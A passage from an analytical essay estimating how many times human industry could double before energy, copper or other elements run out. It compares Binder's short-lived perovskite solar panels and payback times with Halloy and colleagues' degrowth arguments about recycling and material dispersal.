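|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 666 | 0.8 | 530 |
| Loose gravel and sand | 468 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Bricks | 112 | 3 | 340 |
| Asphalt | 79 | 3 | 240 |
| Metals | 47 | 30 | 1,410 |
| Other (wood, paper, glass, plastic) | 28 | 25 | 700 |
| Total | 1,400 | 2.3 | 3,270 |

Metals are 3% of the mass and 43% of the energy. If builders doubled everything in one year, the average power would be

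$$\frac{3.27 \times 10^{21}\ \text{J}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s}} \approx 1.04 \times 10^{14}\ \text{W},$$

or 104 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, which is 19 TW. Yearly doubling would therefore take more than five times all the energy people now use, for materials alone. Spread over twenty years, the same doubling takes about 5 TW.

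Present-day industry provides a rough check on this method. At 2.3 MJ per kilogram, a net addition of 37 Gt a year should take about 85 EJ. The 30 Gt a year given in the World Economic Forum's *This is the total weight of everything humans have created since 1990* (2021) would take 70 EJ. The industries that make steel, cement, chemicals, aluminium and paper use a little over 100 EJ a year, including the oil and gas that become plastic. They should use more than the estimate, because they also replace worn-out things and make fertiliser and packaging, which don't stay in the stock. The method seems accurate to within a factor of about one and a half.

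Including cutting, assembly and transport would raise the estimate, and electrification would lower it. Binder uses 13 MJ per kilogram for steel and 76 for aluminium, compared with the 23 and 212 given earlier, apparently because Binder counts the electricity delivered and not the fuel burned to generate it. With Binder's figures for metals, doubling in one year takes about 80 TW. Efficiency can't improve much further for the main metals, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. Perfect plants would use at best half as much energy, allowing one more doubling.

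An industry of machines takes far more energy per kilogram to build than houses and roads do. Copying the 50 Gt industry from earlier, with 14 Gt of metal and 36 Gt of concrete, would take about 450 EJ, or 9 MJ per kilogram. Doing so in a year would take 14 TW, three-quarters of the world's energy supply. Starting with this industry instead of copying everything people have built would therefore cut the mass by a factor of 28 but the energy by only a factor of 7.

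### How far energy use could double

Sunlight is the only renewable source large enough to matter here. In *The Physics of Sustainability*, Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) give rough upper limits of 10,000 TW for solar panels, 10 TW each for geothermal heat and ocean thermal power, and 1 TW each for rivers and tides. They think industry should shrink, but their solar limit is the same as the one in *The Industrial Explosion*, which forecasts enormous industrial growth.

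*The Industrial Explosion* puts the ceiling at 100 trillion robots, which would use 5% of the 200,000 TW of sunlight that hits the Earth if each needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the limit is about thirty doublings away. Past products got cheaper as production grew, and if robots do the same, Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall to days or weeks before the robots reach the limit.

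Their calculation includes the energy to run robots but not the energy to build them. If a 70-kilogram robot takes 30 MJ per kilogram to make, building it uses 2.1 GJ, as much as running it at 100 watts for eight months. Building new robots would add about 46 watts per existing robot if the population doubled once a year, and about 2,400 watts if it doubled once a week. At the weekly rate, the same sunlight would support only a twenty-fifth as many robots, or between four and five fewer doublings.

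Binder's ceiling is 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 TW. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar panels turn a quarter of that into electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the result, leaving 40 watts per square metre. Panels covering all 149 million square kilometres of land would therefore produce 6 PW. This estimate is generous because it assumes that all land, including Antarctica and Scotland, gets as much sun as a good desert site. To reach 10,000 TW at the same yield, the panels would have to cover all the land and more than a quarter of the ocean.

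| Ceiling | Power (TW) | Doublings from 19 TW | Years if energy use doubles every twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on a tenth of the land | 600 | 5.0 | 100 |
| Panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.3 | 166 |
| 5% of sunlight | 10,000 | 9.0 | 180 |

These counts could be a little low. About two-thirds of today's energy supply ends up as waste heat, mostly from burning fuel, and electric machines waste much less. Doing the same work with a third of the energy would add about 1.6 doublings. Energy use has also taken longer than twenty years to double. It has grown sixfold in the past 75 years, and its 1.7% rise in 2025, if sustained, would double it in about 41 years.

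Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it to space, so using enough energy would make the planet too hot to live on. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that this would happen within roughly 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year, whatever the source of the energy.

Generating 6,000 TW with nuclear plants would also heat the Earth more than generating it with solar panels. The plants would add 12 watts of heat for each square metre of the Earth's surface, about three times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on pale sand or snow would absorb more of it.

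At the fast pace, growth reaches the energy limit sooner than the table indicates, because construction uses more energy than everything else. If the whole built world doubled every year, the first doubling would take 104 TW, the second 208 TW and the sixth about 3,300 TW. The seventh would take 6,700 TW, more than solar panels on all the land could supply. The energy limit therefore permits about six yearly doublings of today's stock, compared with eight at the slow pace. The 50 Gt industry could double about nine times.

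### Panels that repay their energy in days

A ceiling is only useful to an industry that can build up to it. The energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If that time is $T_p$ and the supply grows at rate $g$, the share of its output that goes into its own growth is

$$g \times T_p.$$

When the share reaches 1, nothing is left for anything else, so growth can't exceed $1/T_p$.

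With today's solar panels, that energy limit alone would rule out doubling every year, however much copper there was. Utility-scale silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. When Binder ran the input-output model for an all-electric economy on solar power, and counted everything that power plants need, directly or indirectly, that time came to 1.6 years. This caps growth at 0.64 a year, below the 0.69 needed to double every year.

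Binder then asked how light a solar power system could be if it didn't need to last. Most of the mass in a silicon panel helps it survive decades of weather. An industry that doubles every few months could make do with panels that last one year. Binder's design is more like the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil, and it weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary panel. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples.

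Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, capture the light. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light strongly, and these contain lead, iodine and caesium. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Plastic sheets protect the layers and account for about half of the panel's embodied energy. Copper cables carry the current to a converter, and aluminium lines on steel towers then carry it up to 1,000 kilometres. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night.

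| System | Payback time with today's materials | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels next to the factory, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
| Panels next to the factory, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, no storage | 12.3 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, an energy supply that doubled every year would use 2% of its output for growth. Replacing the parts that wore out after a year would take about another 2%.

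The factories that make the panels also take energy to build, and a new factory has had little time to recover it. Binder estimated this energy for 36 processes, from aluminium smelting to making the power electronics. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, embodies 2.6 terajoules and each year produces metal that embodies 62 terajoules, so it takes 16 days to produce metal embodying as much energy as the cell. If the factories and their construction time are included, the system with lines and storage could double in 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, doubling would take about a month.

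Nobody has built such a system, and the battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder worked out the design with the help of Claude, an AI model. But even if the payback time were ten times as long, doubling every year would still use only a fifth of the output. The design also speeds up only one part of the economy. In Binder's model of today's technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to about 1.5, after which machine tools and steel would be the limit.

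### The elements in the panels

Binder also added up the elements the design needs at four sizes, the smallest roughly equal to today's world energy use. The last column of the table gives the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt. All masses are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
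| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | – | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | – | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 | 3,200 TW |
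| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | beyond 6 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | over 7,500,000 | beyond 6 PW |

Caesium and iodine reserves run out before energy use has doubled twice from today's level. That point is 35 years away at the slow pace and less than two years away at the fast pace. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, but extracting it costs more. Caesium is harder to find, but only the perovskite needs it, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible.

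Tin and nickel reserves last for nearly five doublings and copper reserves for about six. Binder expects copper to run short only when panels cover most of the land. That holds if the USGS estimate of undiscovered copper is correct, because 5,000 million tonnes would be enough for 5,700 TW. The 1,500 million tonnes in the table would be enough for only 1,700 TW, or panels on 28% of the land. The nickel in known resources on land would run out earlier, at about 1,350 TW. Nearly all of it goes into the batteries, so a different battery would solve the problem, as would nickel from the seabed.

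Wagner, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics*, compared the materials perovskite panels need with mine output instead of reserves. Making panels with 1 TW of peak capacity a year would take 11 times the caesium that mines produce annually and, for transparent electrodes, 4.6 times the indium, so manufacturers would have to replace both. It would also take about 37% of the world's iodine output, but Wagner and colleagues think producers could expand enough to supply it.

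Peak capacity is the output in full sun, and Binder's panels average about a sixth of it. At Wagner's ratio, panels averaging 18 TW would therefore use more than a thousand years of caesium production at today's rate. The rate of mining would limit construction long before the size of the reserves did.

Binder's design already avoids some of the other problems that Wagner and colleagues found. It replaces indium with zinc oxide, and organic compounds with nickel oxide. The world makes less than 8 kilograms a year of one of those organic compounds. The design's assumed efficiency of 25% also looks reasonable, since the best all-perovskite tandem cells had reached 30.1% in the laboratory by mid-2025, according to Sekkat, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment*. They warn that nobody is sure how long perovskites last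 outdoors, but this matters much less for a panel that has to last only a year.

The table covers only the power system, which at 6 PW would weigh about 200 Gt, a seventh of today's human-made mass. The industry that used the power would also need copper and nickel.

### The case that matter sets the limit

Halloy and colleagues consider the abundance of sunlight irrelevant. The Earth receives energy all the time but almost no matter, so people have to keep reusing the materials already here. Sunlight replaces the energy people use each day, but scattered metal stays scattered unless someone uses energy, equipment and time to collect it.

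Industry scatters its materials more thoroughly as its products improve. Miners start with ore, where the metal is already concentrated. Refiners then purify it, sometimes to an extreme degree. Silicon for electronics can contain less than one part per billion of impurities and takes around 10,000 MJ per kilogram to make. Manufacturers mix the purified materials again, with up to 20 elements in a single steel alloy, and spread them over millions of small devices. In the European Union, recycled material supplies only 24% of the metals used and 12% of all materials used.

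Sekkat and colleagues report that recyclers recover only 15 to 20% of the silicon and silver in old solar panels. They recover over 96% of the glass, but it is usually too contaminated to become sheet glass again and ends up in cement or road stone. Perovskite layers should be easier to recycle, since mild solvents dissolve them.

Sunlight is also diffuse, so panels need 10 to 100 square kilometres, and enough material to cover them, to deliver the gigawatt that a fossil-fuel power station produces on a small site. Halloy and colleagues conclude that replacing fossil fuels with panels and wind turbines shifts demand from fuel to metals and land. They expect severe damage to the climate and living things before most minerals run out, and they call for "degrowth", a deliberate reduction in how much material and power people use.

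They also object to comparing materials with energy. An energy source that returns less energy than it takes is useless, which gives a clear threshold. Matter has no such threshold, because a kilogram of lithium can't replace a kilogram of iron. This is a fair objection to adding up tonnes of different materials. Counting doublings separately for each element avoids the problem, although the count doesn't show which elements an industry could do without.

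They cite models in which most of the 56 elements that people mine reach peak production before 2100, and copper within 30 to 50 years, but this evidence is weak. Such models fit a bell-shaped curve to past output, so their results depend on an estimate of how much people will ever mine, which is the quantity in dispute. Fitting similar curves to copper grades has produced implausibly small totals.

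The group's newer paper, *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger argument because it is about rates and holds even if ore doesn't run out. The more diluted a material is, the more waste recyclers have to collect and process for each kilogram they recover. Above some level of use, people scatter materials faster than recyclers can gather them with the power that sunlight provides, and the difference has to come from mines. The paper's example is cement and steel, where the important variable is how often people demolish and rebuild, so making buildings last twice as long halves the material needed to replace them.

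The thermodynamic minimum energy for separating copper from ordinary rock is only about 0.4 MJ per kilogram of copper, less than a hundredth of what mining takes today, and it rises only slowly as the copper gets more dilute. Real plants need far more because they have to handle all the rock. Halloy and colleagues accept that the limit is practical rather than thermodynamic, and they don't say at what level of use it would start to apply. Better chemistry could raise that level substantially.

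Even so, the argument points to a real difficulty for Binder's panels. Poor recycling is a modest problem while the system doubles every year. The parts wearing out at any time were made a year earlier, when output was half as large, so scrap could supply at most half of the new material, and recycling none of it would mean about one fewer doubling. Once growth stops, the system depends on recycling. A 6 PW system whose parts last one year would have to replace all 5.3 Gt of its copper annually. If recyclers recovered 95%, mines would still have to supply about 260 million tonnes a year, more than eleven times today's output. Rebuilding the system each year would use only about 3% of its electricity. So a mature system of this kind would run short of copper, nickel or tin while it still had energy to spare, unless its builders switched to durable panels when growth slowed. They would have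 good reason to switch, since durability is a poor investment only while the system is doubling.

### What the two sides assume

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long the industry has to last. Halloy and colleagues call a system sustainable if it can keep itself going for thousands of years. Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar, asks how far and how fast growth could go. For an industry that doubles every year, that is a question about the next decade or so.

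Davidson and Hadshar expect engineers to keep finding ways round shortages, and they cite the human body as evidence that common elements are enough in the end. Forethought, which published their work, also interviewed Binder for its podcast and lists "Why raw-material scarcity isn't a hard barrier" among the topics. Halloy and colleagues argue that substitutes for many metals are poor or don't exist. They also admire living things for using common elements, but conclude that industry should be slow and use little power.

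They also differ on durability. Binder's solar power system can double in weeks partly because nothing in it has to last more than a year. Halloy and colleagues want equipment that people can maintain and repair. They list rapid wear combined with poor recycling as one of five marks of "zombie technologies", their name for systems that keep spreading although they can't last.

They also differ on how much damage is acceptable. Binder rules out relying on fossil fuels because of the carbon dioxide, but the largest case in the element table has panels on every field and forest. Davidson and Hadshar's energy limit is the point at which the planet becomes uninhabitable. Few governments would allow anything close to either. If people kept nine-tenths of the land free of panels, the ceiling would fall by 3.3 doublings, which is more doublings than all the copper in known and expected deposits allows.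 The physics is fairly clear, so most of the uncertainty about the energy limit is about what people would tolerate.

### Which limit comes first

The table compares copper, the scarcest of the metals that industry uses in bulk, with energy from panels covering all land. The copper counts come from the earlier calculation of doublings. Energy allows 8.3 doublings of today's stock at the slow pace and about six at the fast pace, provided panels of Binder's kind work.

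| What industry builds with | Doublings that copper allows | Doubling every twenty years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's materials, known and expected deposits | 2.7 | Copper first, after 54 years | Copper first, in the third year |
| Today's materials, deposits down to 3.3 km | 6.6 | Copper first, after 130 years | Close, after 6 to 7 years |
| A tenth of the copper, known and expected deposits | 6.0 | Copper first, after 120 years | Close, after about 6 years |
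| A hundredth of the copper, known and expected deposits | 9.3 | Energy first, after 166 years | Energy first, after about 6 years |
| Common elements only | No limit from copper | Energy first, after 166 years | Energy first, after about 6 years |

Materials run short before energy, whether growth is slow or fast, if industry keeps using its current mix of materials, but energy runs short first if industry is built from common elements. Between these cases, the answer depends on whether engineers can replace 90% or 99% of the copper. They would have decades to do this if growth is slow, but perhaps only three years before the known copper is gone if growth is fast.

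The last row slightly overstates the number of possible doublings, because the iron in known deposits is also enough for only about three. Further iron would have to come from poorer rock. If extracting it meant breaking every bond in ordinary rock, at 10 MJ per kilogram of rock, iron would take about 200 MJ per kilogram. There would then be enough energy for five doublings at the fast pace instead of six.

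The same calculation for copper shows why the fifteen doublings in ordinary rock can't be achieved. Skinner's estimate for rock below the mineralogical barrier implies 30 to 65 GJ per kilogram of copper, and Bardi's machine would use 400 GJ. Doubling the 870 million tonnes now in use within one year would therefore take between 800 and 11,000 TW. Solar panels on all the land could power three such doublings at the low end, and not even one at the high end. Growth in the use of a metal can stop before the metal runs out, if what remains is so dilute that there isn't enough energy to extract it.

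For the first few years of fast growth, mining capacity is a tighter limit than the total material in the crust or the energy available from the sun. By the earlier estimate, a small industry that doubled every year would outgrow today's copper mines at about 1.7 Gt of machinery. Producing the materials for another 1.7 Gt would take about 50 EJ, only 8% of the world's annual energy supply. Unless its builders had replaced most of the copper by then, the industry would run short of mined copper before it ran short of energy.
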